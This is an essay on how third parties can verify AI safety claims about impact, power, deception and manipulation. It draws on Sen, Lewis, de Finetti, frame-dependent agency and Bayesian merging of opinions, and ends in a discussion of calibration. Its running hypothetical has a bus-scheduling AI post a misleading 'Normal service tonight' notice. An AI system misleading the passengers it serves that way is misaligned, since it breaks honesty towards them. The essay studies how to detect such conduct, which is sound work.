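# Safety properties that depend on an agent's beliefs or goals, and how a third party can verify them

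## What it means for a property to depend on an agent, and when it is still objective

A property is agent-relative if something has it only in relation to an agent's beliefs, goals or situation. An agent is anything that acts on beliefs and goals, such as a person, a company or perhaps a machine. Many questions about the safety of an AI system involve agent-relative properties, and four of these come up often. The impact of an action on a person is the difference it makes to what that person can achieve. Power is the ability to reach many different goals. Deception is getting someone to believe something the deceiver believes is false. Manipulation is getting someone to do or want something by bypassing their reasoning.

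A developer may claim that its system scores low on all four. Buyers and regulators will want a verifier to check the claim, a third party who is neither the developer nor the person affected. But a verifier does not share the affected person's beliefs or goals, so if the property exists only relative to those, it may be unclear what the verifier can check.

Suppose an AI system that runs a city's buses cancels the last bus on one route. A night nurse without a car loses her ride home, while her neighbour, who drives, loses nothing. The system then posts the notice "Normal service tonight", which misleads a passenger who assumes it covers her bus, but not one who knows that the operator never counts last buses as part of normal service. Control of the timetable gives the system great power relative to goals about who gets where in the city, but very little relative to goals about the price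 of wheat. A taxi advertisement that plays on the fear of walking home in the dark may bypass a frightened passenger's reasoning but not a calmer passenger's.

### The missing slot

"How big was the impact of cancelling the bus?" has no answer until we say for whom, just as "is that building on the left of the road?" has no answer until we give a direction of travel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, used the building example in his 2008 essay *2-Place and 1-Place Words* to illustrate the general mistake of overlooking such an input. His main example is the old pulp-magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman. The artist assumes that the monster would find her attractive because she simply is attractive. But attractiveness depends on both the admirer and the person admired, and the artist has unknowingly used himself as the admirer. Naming the admirer removes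 the confusion. If the woman scores 5 on the artist's scale and 0.01 on the monster's, everyone, including the monster, can agree on both numbers.

Impact can be made objective in the same way, although it has more parameters. It depends on an action, a person, that person's beliefs and goals, a baseline and a model of the world. The baseline is the course of events we compare the action's effects with, and the model is a set of assumptions about what leads to what. Everything except the action is a parameter that must be fixed before a claim about impact is true or false. Once we fix the nurse, her wish to get home, yesterday's timetable and ordinary assumptions about distances and taxis, the size of the impact is as much a fact as the length of the route.

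A verifier must still establish that the agent has the goal in question, which will usually be harder than working out how an event affects someone with that goal. *2-Place and 1-Place Words* makes a similar distinction between the fact that the woman scores 5 on a certain scale and the empirical fact that the artist judges by that scale. Working out what a cancelled bus does to someone who wants to be home by midnight is mostly arithmetic, but the verifier needs evidence about the nurse to establish that she wants to be home by midnight more than she wants an extra hour's pay.

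### Beliefs and goals as numbers

To fill the slots exactly, researchers usually write beliefs as probabilities and goals as scores. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80 per cent confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences in possibilities that exclude one another, and between them leave nothing out, must add up to 1. When evidence arrives, the believer drops to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out and scales up the rest by a common factor. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the result is Bayes' rule:

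P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the believer's credence before this evidence came in, and P(H | E) is the credence afterwards.

For the notice about normal service, H is "my bus is running". Suppose the nurse expects such a notice with probability 0.9 if her bus is running and 0.3 if it is not. If her prior was 0.5, the rule gives her a credence of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. A colleague who has heard talk of cuts, and whose prior was 0.1, reads the same words and applies the same rule but ends at 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. A third reader, who knows that such notices do not cover last buses, expects the notice equally in either case, and her credence does not change. So a claim about what the notice led people to believe depends on the reader's prior and her expectations about how notices work.

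Bayesians disagree about which priors are allowed. Subjective Bayesians, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allow any coherent prior, which roughly means any prior that follows the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, so it must spread credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Coherence alone allows priors so strange that someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, becomes less confident that the next one will be black.

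A goal can similarly be written as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world. An agent with that goal prefers the course of action it expects to bring the highest total. The nurse's reward function for the evening might assign 1 to any state in which she is home by midnight and 0 to the rest. This is crude because it ignores whether she arrives exhausted and what she had to pay, though a richer function could include both. The crude version is still useful because a verifier can see exactly which goal is being assumed and object to it.

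### Relative, subjective, arbitrary

A claim can be relative without being arbitrary or a matter of opinion, though people who dismiss a claim as "just relative" often mean one of those things. For example, the left side of a camera's field of view is relative to the camera, but it doesn't depend on any mind.

"Subjective" is ambiguous. The philosophy paper *Objectivity Without Space* separates a metaphysical sense, in which something is subjective if its existence depends on a mind, from an epistemic sense, which applies to things that are about something, such as beliefs and theories. A headache is subjective in the metaphysical sense because it exists only if someone feels it. But the question of whether a particular person had a headache last night still has a right answer, and a careless or prejudiced judge can get it wrong. Deception and manipulation also happen partly in someone's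 mind, but that alone does not make claims about them matters of opinion.

The word "arbitrary" is best kept for choices. A choice of parameters is arbitrary if nobody can give a reason for it that others must weigh. Suppose the bus operator reports that cancelling the last bus had almost no impact, but its baseline was a plan to close the whole route, which nobody had seriously considered. The figure is true relative to that baseline, but the choice of baseline is arbitrary because nobody else has any reason to care about it.

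Agent-relative properties are easily confused with agent-relative reasons, a notion from ethics. Philosophers call a reason for action agent-relative when its general form refers back to the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of phoning someone because the call will make them happy. If my reason is that the call will make *somebody* happy, it is agent-neutral, since a stranger's happiness would do as well. If my reason is that it will make *my friend* happy, it is agent-relative. Thomas Nagel drew the distinction and Derek Parfit gave it its present name. It concerns what people ought to do, while an agent-relative property describes how things are, so a reason can be agent-neutral even when it involves an agent-relative property. For example, a regulator can have an agent-neutral reason to limit harm to residents even though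 the size of the harm is different relative to each of them.

The entry also distinguishes agent-relative reasons from appraiser-relativism, the thesis that the same moral judgement can be true when one person makes it and false when another does. Whether a person had an agent-relative reason has one answer, whoever is asking. Claims about agent-relative properties should work the same way. Their truth may depend on the affected person, but if it also depended on the verifier, there would be no common fact to verify.

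### Sen on position and objectivity

Sen (1992) argues in *Objectivity and Position* that a statement can depend on the observer's position and still be objective. He disputes Nagel's picture of objectivity as a "view from nowhere", on which a view becomes more objective the less it depends on the viewer's make-up and place in the world. Sen replies that every observation is made from some position, and that sometimes we want to know how things look from there. For example, the statement that the moon looks small from Earth depends on the speaker's position, but it is objective because anyone else in the same place could confirm it. It is also consistent with what astronomers know about the moon's mass.

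Sen calls a judgement of this kind positionally objective because anyone in the same specified position would reach it. He contrasts this with subjectivity, for which he takes two marks from the *Oxford English Dictionary*. The first is having its source in the mind, which he calls "mental manufacture"; his example is an honest racist who has never checked his beliefs against any observation. The second is being peculiar to one person, so that others in the same position cannot reproduce the observation. Objectivity therefore requires that the verdict stay the same when a different person judges from the same position (person-invariance), but not that it stay the same from every position (position-invariance). I think Sen would say that most suspicion of agent-relative properties comes from demanding position-invariance when objectivity requires only person-invariance.

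Sen calls the further step of going beyond a single position trans-positional objectivity. The judge gathers observations from different positions and forms a view that makes sense of them together, as astronomers did for the size of the moon. Sen does not guarantee that such a view always exists, or that there is only one. He also applies the distinction to betting on a covered coin.

Sen's evidence on health shows why a verifier often needs both kinds of objectivity. At the time of the lecture, the Indian state of Kerala had a life expectancy of more than 70 years, against an Indian average of 57, and by far the highest rate of self-reported illness in the country. People in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh reported very little illness and died at extremely high rates. Sen's explanation is that schooling and regular medical care make people healthier and also better at noticing what is wrong with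 them. In a study of Bengal in 1944, after the famine, widows hardly ever reported being in "indifferent health", while many widowers did. These reports are systematic and give good evidence of how life looked from the respondents' position, but poor evidence of who was ill. A verifier who measures impact or manipulation only by asking the people affected can make the same mistake, since someone who has lost options gradually, or whose reasoning an advertisement has bypassed, may sincerely report that nothing is wrong.

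### The frightened man and the umbrella

Sen raises a difficulty for his own account. A terrified man sees a rolled umbrella in someone's hand and falsely believes it is a gun. But if the description of his position includes his terror, anyone in that position would also have seen a gun, so his observation is positionally objective. More generally, if causes determine what people observe, then a thorough enough description of a person's circumstances and state of mind will make any of their observations positionally objective, including the racist's.

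This goes wrong because the position has become so narrow that only one person fits it. Person-invariance is then trivially satisfied, since no second person can occupy the position and disagree. Sen accepts that the content of "objective from this position" changes with the list of parameters, and regards that as part of the approach. His defence is that the list need not be so long. With a shorter list, such as meeting someone who is carrying a rolled umbrella in good light, taking the umbrella for a gun can fail to be objective. He notes in passing that this bears on the "reasonable man" of the law.

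Sen does not give a rule for where the list of positional parameters should end, but one of his examples contains a usable test. In a society that reserves skilled jobs for men, many people believe that women lack the skills. This belief is positionally objective if the position includes enough detail about the believer's upbringing and conformism, but not if the position is only living in that society, because people can live there and think otherwise. The test is whether the stated position guarantees the belief or only makes it common. This helps identify claims that depend on unstated parameters, but it doesn't determine which parameters to state. Readers of Sen have not settled that question by excluding feelings. Baujard and Gilardone (2016) separate his positional views from individual preferences, but hold that a position includes sentiments as well as information.

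The remaining choices about which facts to include in the agent's description have to depend on the purpose of the question. The man's fear belongs in an explanation of why he ran, but not in an assessment of whether he had good grounds for thinking he was in danger, because including it there would assume the answer. Both sides of a dispute about an AI system can abuse this freedom to choose what to include. A developer accused of deceiving passengers can describe a reader so well informed that no notice would ever mislead her, and an accuser can describe one so anxious that every notice would. Each verdict might be correct for the reader described. The list of parameters therefore has to be limited, and whoever limits it has to give a reason that the other side would also recognize as a reason.

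### Is the system an agent at all?

So far the agent has been the person affected. Deception and power also depend on the agent who deceives or holds power, and there the worry is more serious, because whether a machine has goals at all may be a matter of choice. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue this from within reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has goals and adapts its actions to them. They argue that each condition requires a commitment from outside the system, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

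The choice of boundary is the easiest to see. A person feeling their way with a stick can count as one system with or without the stick, and a programmer can draw the line around a whole neural network or only its last few layers. Whether a system originates its actions depends on which variables go into the causal model. In some cases, one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another plausible set does not. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed table that pairs each input with an output adapts if responding to its inputs is enough, but not if the table itself has to change.

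The strongest argument against objectivity concerns goals, since any behaviour can be described as pursuing one. A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees behaves just as if its goal were to set 20 degrees, and a rock rolling downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom. Mathematically, a reward function that assigns zero to every state makes every action equally good, so it fits all possible behaviour, and observation alone can never rule it out. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour must add some principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to get a useful answer.

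Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on "arbitrary commitments". Their argument supports the dependence much better than it supports calling the commitments arbitrary. If two plausible frames give different verdicts about a system, the system alone does not settle the matter, but there may still be a good reason to prefer one frame. They name some candidates, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat something as an agent when doing so is useful for understanding it, but they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Their argument is also philosophical, with no formal proof, and several of their claims are only that frames give different verdicts on some systems. Every sensible frame could still give the same verdict on many others.

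Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject frame-dependent accounts of agency in a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They object that frame-dependence "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so agency could no longer be objective. They instead classify systems by how they internally turn inputs into outputs. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have memory but process their inputs by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule changes in response to the system's own past outputs. Only Class III systems meet the proposed condition for agency, which is necessary but not sufficient.

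They tried this on three simulated devices: a thermostatic switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it) and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. All three received the same regular wave. The switch responded instantly and kept no trace of the past. The plain memristor's response repeatedly traced the same loop, which is a sign of memory, and the adaptive one's loop drifted over time. The analysis was the same for all three, so the differences come from the devices. This suggests that a property can depend on the frame without being entirely up to the observer.

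The measure also depends on how the system is described. Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang controller is also one that switches fully on or fully off. In their simulation, the thermostat's switch flips on a timer, independently of the input, which is not the obvious way to model a thermostat. As with the fixed table, the line between Class II and Class III depends on what counts as part of the rule. The adaptive memristor changes its sensitivity according to equations that never change. The rule evolves if it includes the sensitivity, but if the sensitivity is treated as part of the device's internal memory, the rule is fixed and the device drops to Class II. Kagan and colleagues also acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its surroundings can be fuzzy, especially when one system sits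 inside another.

So the footnote's inference fails, because something can depend on both a frame and the system, as the moon's apparent size depends on both its distance and the moon itself. Kagan and colleagues' own analysis includes an example. To track how each device's sensitivity changed, they fitted a line to four seconds of data at a time. They explain that a shorter window makes the estimates noisy, while a longer one smooths away the changes they were looking for. Because they justified the window and used the same one for every device, their choice doesn't make the comparison a matter of perspective.

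*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) also tries to define agents formally. Its definition depends on what counts as outside the system, how one groups the system's states, the time horizons, and a policy for keeping the system in existence. The paper explicitly compares systems only under matched choices of all of these. This makes the comparison fair, but a different set of matched choices might rank the systems in a different order.

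*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the further objection that if an outside agent has to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings, an infinite regress follows, presumably because another agent must then draw a boundary around that one. This would be a serious problem if a system became an agent because someone drew a boundary around it. But just as "left of the road" requires a direction but doesn't require a traveller, a claim about agency requires a stated boundary but doesn't depend on who states it.

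### What a verifier has to be able to answer

A verifier can check a claim such as "this system has little impact on passengers" or "this notice deceived nobody" once they can answer four questions about it.

1. Which parameters does it depend on? For impact that means at least whose abilities, which goals, what baseline and what model of the world. A report of "low impact" that leaves one of them blank is not yet true or false.

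2. Who chose them, and why? A baseline that the operator picked after seeing the results deserves more suspicion than one it announced beforehand. The reason matters more than the timing, though, and it has to be one that the nurse would have to weigh as well as the operator.

3. Would another judge, given the same parameters, reach the same verdict? This is Sen's person-invariance, and a verifier can test it by handing the case to a second judge who has not seen the first one's answer. If the parameters include something that only one person could ever know, the test is not available, and the claim rests on that person's word.

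4. Does the verdict survive other reasonable choices? Measured against yesterday's timetable or last year's, for a nurse who must be home by midnight or by one, losing the last bus is a serious loss, and the verdict holds. Averaged over all the city's passengers it nearly vanishes. When a verdict flips like that, the verifier can still certify something true, namely that the impact is small for the average passenger and large for people who work nights and do not drive.

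## Objective chance and agreement between people with different beliefs

Probability is the best-studied quantity that seems both personal and factual. People with different information give the same event different probabilities, yet some probabilities look plainly wrong. Philosophers and mathematicians have tried for about a century to explain how probability can be both. Some of their explanations include exact conditions under which people who start with different credences will end up agreeing.

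Sen illustrates the puzzle with a coin that everyone accepts as fair. You toss it, look at the result and cover it with your palm. A friend then has to decide what bets to take on heads. You know how it landed, but your friend should still give heads a credence of 0.5. Sen thinks she would be silly to take a 1-to-10 bet on heads because of a hunch. Anyone else in her position should reach the same figure, so it is positionally objective. He concludes that rational "subjective" probabilities depend on objective considerations just as scientific ones do, but the considerations differ because your friend has to bet using what she can know from her position.

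But Sen's example depends on everyone agreeing in advance that the coin is fair. Suppose two people sit in the same seat and look at the same palm, but one of them suspects that the coin is bent. We can't learn from the example which of them is right, or what there is for them to be right about.

### What the number describes

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician writing in the 1930s, held that credences are the only probabilities there are. He therefore had to explain why statisticians talk about a coin's unknown chance of heads and seem to learn it by tossing. His explanation starts from exchangeability. A person's credences about a series of tosses are exchangeable if order makes no difference to her, so that she gives heads-heads-tails the same probability as tails-heads-heads. De Finetti proved that if her credences about an endless series are exchangeable, there is exactly one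 probability distribution F over the numbers p from 0 to 1 such that, for every particular sequence of n tosses with k heads in it,

P(sequence) = ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) dF(p)

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the sequence if the tosses are independent and each has the same chance p of heads. The integral averages this over all values of p, with weights from F. So she bets exactly like someone who believes the coin has an unknown chance of heads, with prior F over its value. If F is spread evenly, for example, she gives each order of two heads and one tail 1/12, and after two heads she gives a third head 3/4. These figures all follow from her credences about tosses, even though she seems to have learned something about the coin's chance. For de Finetti, talk of an unknown chance is a convenient way of describing those credences. Spohn, in *Chance and Necessity*, treats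 chance as something we project onto the world, and presents this account as a reinterpretation of de Finetti.

De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that could continue indefinitely. Two draws without replacement from a bag with one black and one white ball are exchangeable, but no average over fixed chances gives two blacks a probability of zero and each mixed order a probability of one half. Exchangeability is also a judgement that a coherent person may not make. For example, someone who suspects that the coin gets swapped overnight will think the order of the results matters. Two people who both judge the tosses exchangeable can still have different distributions F, and de Finetti would not say that either is mistaken.

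David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), also calls himself a subjectivist, but he thinks that science needs chances as well as credences. He uses a questionnaire to show how the two are related. If you are sure that a coin due to be tossed at noon has a 50 per cent chance of heads, how confident should you be that it will land heads? Lewis answers 50 per cent. His answer is the same if you learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses but remain sure that the chance this time is 50 per cent, because past tosses are evidence about the next one only through what they tell you about its chance. But if a fairly reliable witness tells you that afternoon that the coin landed heads, your credence should be close to 100 per cent, even though you are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50 per cent.

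In the last question you are unsure of the chance. You have credence 0.27 that it is 50 per cent, 0.22 that it is 35 per cent and 0.51 that it is 80 per cent. Your credence in heads should then be the weighted average, 0.135 + 0.077 + 0.408 = 0.62. Lewis sums up all four answers in what he calls the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x

C is any credence function someone could reasonably have before seeing any evidence. A is the outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at that time. Evidence is admissible if it affects credence in the outcome only by affecting credence about the chance. The history of the coin up to noon is normally admissible, and the witness's report is not. Without this restriction the principle would be inconsistent, since it would require a person who had just watched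 the coin land heads to keep a credence of 0.5 in heads. Lewis admits that he has no definition of admissibility, only examples and some sufficient conditions, and *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* objects that nobody agrees on what should count as admissible.

Lewis's account fits the covered coin well. He holds that the past is no longer chancy, so once the coin has landed, its chance of being heads is 1 or 0. The 0.5 is the chance just before the toss, and your friend should still go by it because everything she knows was already admissible then. You have peeked, so you have inadmissible evidence, and the two of you can rightly have different credences while agreeing completely about the chance.

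Lewis argues that if people start from any reasonable credences and condition on the complete history of the world up to a given time, and on the complete truth about how chances depend on history, their credences must equal the chances at that time. They would therefore agree even if they started from different credences, but no verifier will ever have that much information. Lewis also declines to say what separates a reasonable starting point from an unreasonable one, and relies on our being able to tell.

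The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that probability is in the mind but that we are not free to choose it, because a person's information fixes the one correct prior. He advised writing P(A | I) and never just P(A), where I stands for everything the person knows at the outset. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes up this view in *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (2008). His best example is the ten trillionth decimal digit of pi, which nobody had yet computed. The digit isn't random and there is no series of tosses to observe, but a person who refuses to risk a dollar to win a thousand by betting that it isn't 4 is throwing money away. Her uncertainty is a fact about her, but she can't make the digit more likely to be a 4 by deciding to feel confident.

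The weakest part of Jaynes's position is the claim that information always determines a single prior. Suppose we know only that a bus took between one and two minutes to cover a mile. If we spread our credence evenly over the possible times, the probability that it took less than a minute and a half is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the possible speeds, from 30 to 60 miles an hour, the probability is 2/3, because the bus took less than a minute and a half if its speed was above 40. Both priors look free from bias. Jaynes proposed choosing between such priors by looking for symmetries in the problem, but this method works only when the problem has enough symmetries.

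Yudkowsky's requirement is weaker. He accepts that a mind could have any prior, including one that gives a lottery ticket a 0.9 probability of winning. You and the ticket's owner can agree on what follows from each other's priors, but you will still think that the ticket's probability of winning is one in a hundred million. Yudkowsky calls probability "subjectively objective" because this is how it looks from inside any mind that calculates it. He adds that there is no standpoint without a prior from which to settle the dispute. He may be right, but that doesn't help a verifier, who also has a prior. Your probability meets Sen's requirement of person-invariance only if the prior counts as part of the position, and then the owner's 0.9 meets it too.

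The covered coin is an easy case for everyone, but the hard case is two people who have the same information and different priors. A verifier may not have to decide whose prior is right, because the difference between priors sometimes stops mattering.

### Agreement through evidence

Suppose two people watch the same coin. Each has a Beta prior, which is a standard way of spreading credence over the coin's long-run frequency of heads. A Beta(a, b) prior has its average at a / (a + b), and after k heads in n tosses the person's credence that the next toss will be heads is

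(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Suppose two people have different priors for a coin's chance of heads. One has Beta(1, 1), which is uniform. The other has Beta(20, 20), which is concentrated around one half, as if from long experience with ordinary coins. Both start with a probability of 0.5 for heads. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, their probabilities are 8/12 = 0.667 and 27/50 = 0.540. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, they are 701/1,002 = 0.700 and 720/1,040 = 0.692. The second prior has the same weight as 40 tosses, so it has a large effect after 10 real tosses but little effect after 1,000.

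However, they agree less than these figures suggest. Even after 1,000 tosses, the first has a credence of about 0.6 that the coin's long-run frequency of heads is above 0.696, while the second has a credence of about 0.4. Forecasts of the next toss converge much sooner than opinions about whether the frequency is above a given threshold, and safety standards often use thresholds.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this in 1962. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums it up as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with simulations, gives the exact statement. Suppose Ann and Bob each have credences about an endless stream of results. After each result, take the largest gap between their credences in any event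 about the rest of the stream. If Bob gives zero credence to every event to which Ann does, then he is certain (has credence 1) that this gap will shrink to zero. For Ann to be certain of it as well, she must also give zero credence to every event to which Bob does.

The condition is strict because it covers events that nobody could observe in a finite time. In QuantEcon's example, one person is certain that a coin's frequency of heads is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75. Neither rules out any finite run of results, but each is certain of a long-run frequency that the other considers impossible. Their credences in heads on the next toss stay 0.45 apart forever, and d stays at 1. Two people who are open-minded about each single result can also fail to merge if they disagree about how the process changes. Suppose that one person expects every reading from a noisy instrument to average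 zero, and the other expects the mth reading to average c/√m for some fixed number c. Their forecasts of single readings grow closer, but d stays at 1. If the second person expects c/m instead, the difference fades quickly enough for them to merge. The condition is stricter than necessary for someone who only cares about the near future. *Compatible Measures and Merging* (Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1996) studies weaker conditions under which predictions of the near future merge.

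Even when the condition holds, merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic who starts with a credence of 0.11 in heads and an optimist who starts at 0.89, watching a coin whose true frequency of heads is 0.65. After 600 tosses, d fell from 0.99 to 0.23. In another 80 runs, with the coin's frequency drawn each time from the sceptic's prior, d averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Merging was slowest for coins that almost never came up heads, because the optimist initially gave such coins almost no credence. This is a problem for safety work, where the most important failures are often rare.

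Shared evidence can also increase disagreement before reducing it. In a QuantEcon example with five possibilities, the first observation raises one person's expected value of d from 0.200 to 0.233 and the other's from 0.200 to 0.300. The bus notice similarly widened the gap between the nurse and her colleague from 0.4 to 0.5.

Bayesians consider this theorem important. According to *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2018), the standard reply to the complaint that priors are subjective is that the subjectivity is only temporary, and this reply is based on merging results. *Bayesian chance* (Harper, Chow and Murray, 2012) argues for adding de Finetti's convergence results to Lewis's account of chance. But people whose beliefs merge can still agree on something false. For example, if two people are sure that every toss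 comes from the same one of two coins, when in fact the coins are switched at random, more data will lead both people to settle on the coin that fits better, and both will be wrong.

Two people can also agree on the data and still disagree about what lies behind them. Suppose two residents read a punctuality log that the bus operator publishes, and every entry reads "on time". Each considers three hypotheses: that the buses are always on time, that half are late but the operator leaves those out, and that half are late and the operator logs everything. The first resident's credences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the second's are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Enough entries all but rule out the third hypothesis, but they fit the first two equally well. However long the log becomes, the first resident's credence that the buses are punctual approaches 2/3 and the second's approaches 1/3. Blackwell and Dubins's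 theorem still holds, because it covers only the data that both people see, and both residents confidently predict that the next entry will read "on time".

Some safety claims meet these conditions reasonably well. A developer and a regulator may disagree about how often a notice misleads passengers. If they test it on a thousand passengers, chosen in a way they both accept, and both see all the results, their estimates will end up close together. This requires plenty of shared evidence and a process that stays the same while they collect it. If the developer keeps the logs private, the regulator lacks evidence that the developer has. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem deals with people who have different private information, but it assumes that they start from a common prior. If the developer replaces the model every month, results from the old model are evidence about the new one only if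 both sides accept that the two are alike.

A claim about what one person came to believe in one conversation rarely meets any of these conditions. The nurse can read the notice for the first time only once, so there is no series of trials to observe, and nobody else saw how she understood it. The verifier can treat her as one of the thousand tested passengers, but then has to decide which passengers to group her with. Chloé de Canson's *Beliefs About the Unobserved* (2020) describes the same difficulty in medicine, where a patient's probability of lung cancer depends on whether we count him among all patients, smokers or heavy smokers. The nurse's probability of having been misled likewise depends on whether we count her among all passengers, night workers or night workers who have seen such notices before. More data will make each of these figures more precise but won't show the verifier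 which one to use.

### Agreement through dynamics

People can also agree without any shared evidence if the process producing the outcome scrambles its starting point thoroughly enough. The mathematical result behind this is the method of arbitrary functions, which dates to Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré in the late nineteenth century. De Canson explains it with a simplified roulette wheel that has only alternating red and black wedges of equal size. The wheel is deterministic, and the speed of the spin fixes where it stops. A slightly faster spin carries it on to the next wedge. If we lay out all the possible speeds in a line and colour each by its result, we get thin bands of alternating red and black.

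If someone's credences about the speed change little from one band to the next, each red band gets about as much probability as the black band beside it, and red gets about 0.5 in total. The credences can otherwise be arbitrary, which is how the method got its name.

If the bands are equally wide, and a person's credences about the speed rise to one peak and then fall, neighbouring bands nearly cancel, and the probability of red differs from 0.5 by at most half the probability of the likeliest band. Two gamblers may agree on almost nothing about the speed, with one expecting gentle spins and the other violent ones. But if neither gives any band a probability above 2 per cent, both must give red a probability between 0.49 and 0.51.

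The philosopher Wayne Myrvold builds an account of objective probability on this. In passages de Canson quotes, Myrvold argues that the dynamics of such a system "lead all reasonable credences" to about the same value, and calls the result an epistemic chance, a term he takes from Jonathan Schaffer. The chance is epistemic because it starts from credences about the speed. But when people disagree about the probability of red, Myrvold thinks it makes sense to call one of their values more correct than another.

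Such an account allows chances between 0 and 1 in deterministic systems, which Lewis's does not. The complete history of a deterministic wheel includes the speed of the spin, so for Lewis the chance that it stops on red must be 0 or 1 once it has been spun. Yet casinos make money by assuming a chance in between. (Lewis thinks that real coin tosses are chancy, because air resistance depends partly on the random making and breaking of chemical bonds.) Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* proposes a related account, which applies the method to reasonable initial credences.

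Both accounts rely heavily on the word "reasonable". Someone who timed the wheel with a good enough instrument could reasonably put nearly all her credence on one or two bands, and she would win a lot of money. So we can use the method to work out where all reasonable credences end up only if we exclude people with that kind of information. This is Lewis's problem of admissible evidence again, and it means that an epistemic chance has at least one parameter, the evidence we allow the person to have.

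De Canson raises a more basic doubt about whether the method establishes objectivity at all, or at least whether it does so through the physics of the wheel. De Canson argues that people who think the method establishes objectivity mean one of three things by "objective".

They may mean that the probability describes the world rather than somebody's state of mind. The method alone can't establish this, because its output is the same kind of probability as its input. Credences about speeds give credences about colours, and frequencies of speeds give frequencies of colours.

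They may instead mean that some credences are correct, so that people who disagree can't both be right. De Canson replies that any such correctness comes from a much more general rule against having two different credences in the same state of affairs. In the example, an urn holds six numbered balls, and the odd-numbered ones are white. Someone who doesn't know this might have a credence of 0.1 in drawing each of balls 1, 3 and 5, and so 0.3 in drawing one of them, but 0.5 in drawing a white ball. The two credences can't both be correct, because they are about the same event. She has made the same mistake as a gambler whose credences about the speed imply a credence of 0.5 in red, but who has a credence of 1/3. The dynamics can't explain why she is wrong, because nothing in the urn moves.

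Finally, they may mean that the probability of red hardly changes when the probabilities of the speeds do. De Canson accepts that the method shows this, but calls it robustness and denies that it is a kind of objectivity. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later, many properties are real even though they are not robust at all.

De Canson is right that the method can't turn a credence into a feature of the world, and the urn shows that motion is not essential. A thousand numbered balls, alternately blue and white, would work as well as the wheel for anyone with smooth credences about the number drawn. But robustness is valuable to a verifier whatever we call it, because people's credences about the speed would be very hard to determine. The method shows that any credences within a stated range give nearly the same verdict, so nobody has to determine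 them exactly.

De Canson also suggests using the method to tell experimenters when they needn't worry about reproducing the exact starting conditions. Auditors could also use it to draw samples. Suppose a bus app shows a passenger one of two notices, depending on whether she opens it in an even or an odd millisecond. The operator, the passenger and the verifier may disagree about when she travels, but none of them has credences concentrated on even milliseconds, so all three give each notice a probability of about 0.5. If the verifier chooses which conversations to inspect by the same rule, none of the three can object that someone's beliefs about passengers biased the sample. The agreement would break down if the operator could control the millisecond.

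People with different credences about the wheel's speed end up with similar credences in red, because a small change in speed turns red into black and back many times over, so their differences average out. Passengers' different priors about whether the bus is running don't average out when they read the notice. If two passengers read the same notice and have the same expectations about when such notices appear, the one with the higher prior that the bus is running will also have the higher credence afterwards, by Bayes' rule. So a verifier who wants to know what the notice led the nurse to believe still has to find out her prior.

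## Whether an outsider can test someone's probabilities

A verifier who can't tell whose prior is right can still record the probability a forecaster states each day and whether the event happens. But it isn't obvious what even a few years of these records reveal about the forecaster's knowledge. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) explains that a prediction can be any probability, while we only observe whether the event happened. If a forecaster gives a 25 per cent chance of rain and it rains, we can't say she was wrong.

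### Calibration and the Brier score

The usual remedy is to group the forecasts. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the events to which she gives a probability of 30 per cent happen in the long run, and likewise for every other figure she uses. A survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), *Calibration*, measures how far she falls short with a calibration score:

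C = Σ (ρ(p) − p)² × n(p) / t

Here n(p) is the number of days on which she said p, ρ(p) is the fraction of those days on which it rained, t is the total number of days, and the sum runs over all the probabilities she used. A perfect score is zero. The survey quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who gave a probability of 65 per cent to rosy scenarios that happened 15 per cent of the time. If they had made no other forecasts, their score would be 0.5² = 0.25.

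Calibration requires very little knowledge. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days and a forecaster says "30 per cent" every day. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A second forecaster, who knows the weather in advance and says 100 per cent before every wet day and 0 before every dry one, is also perfectly calibrated.

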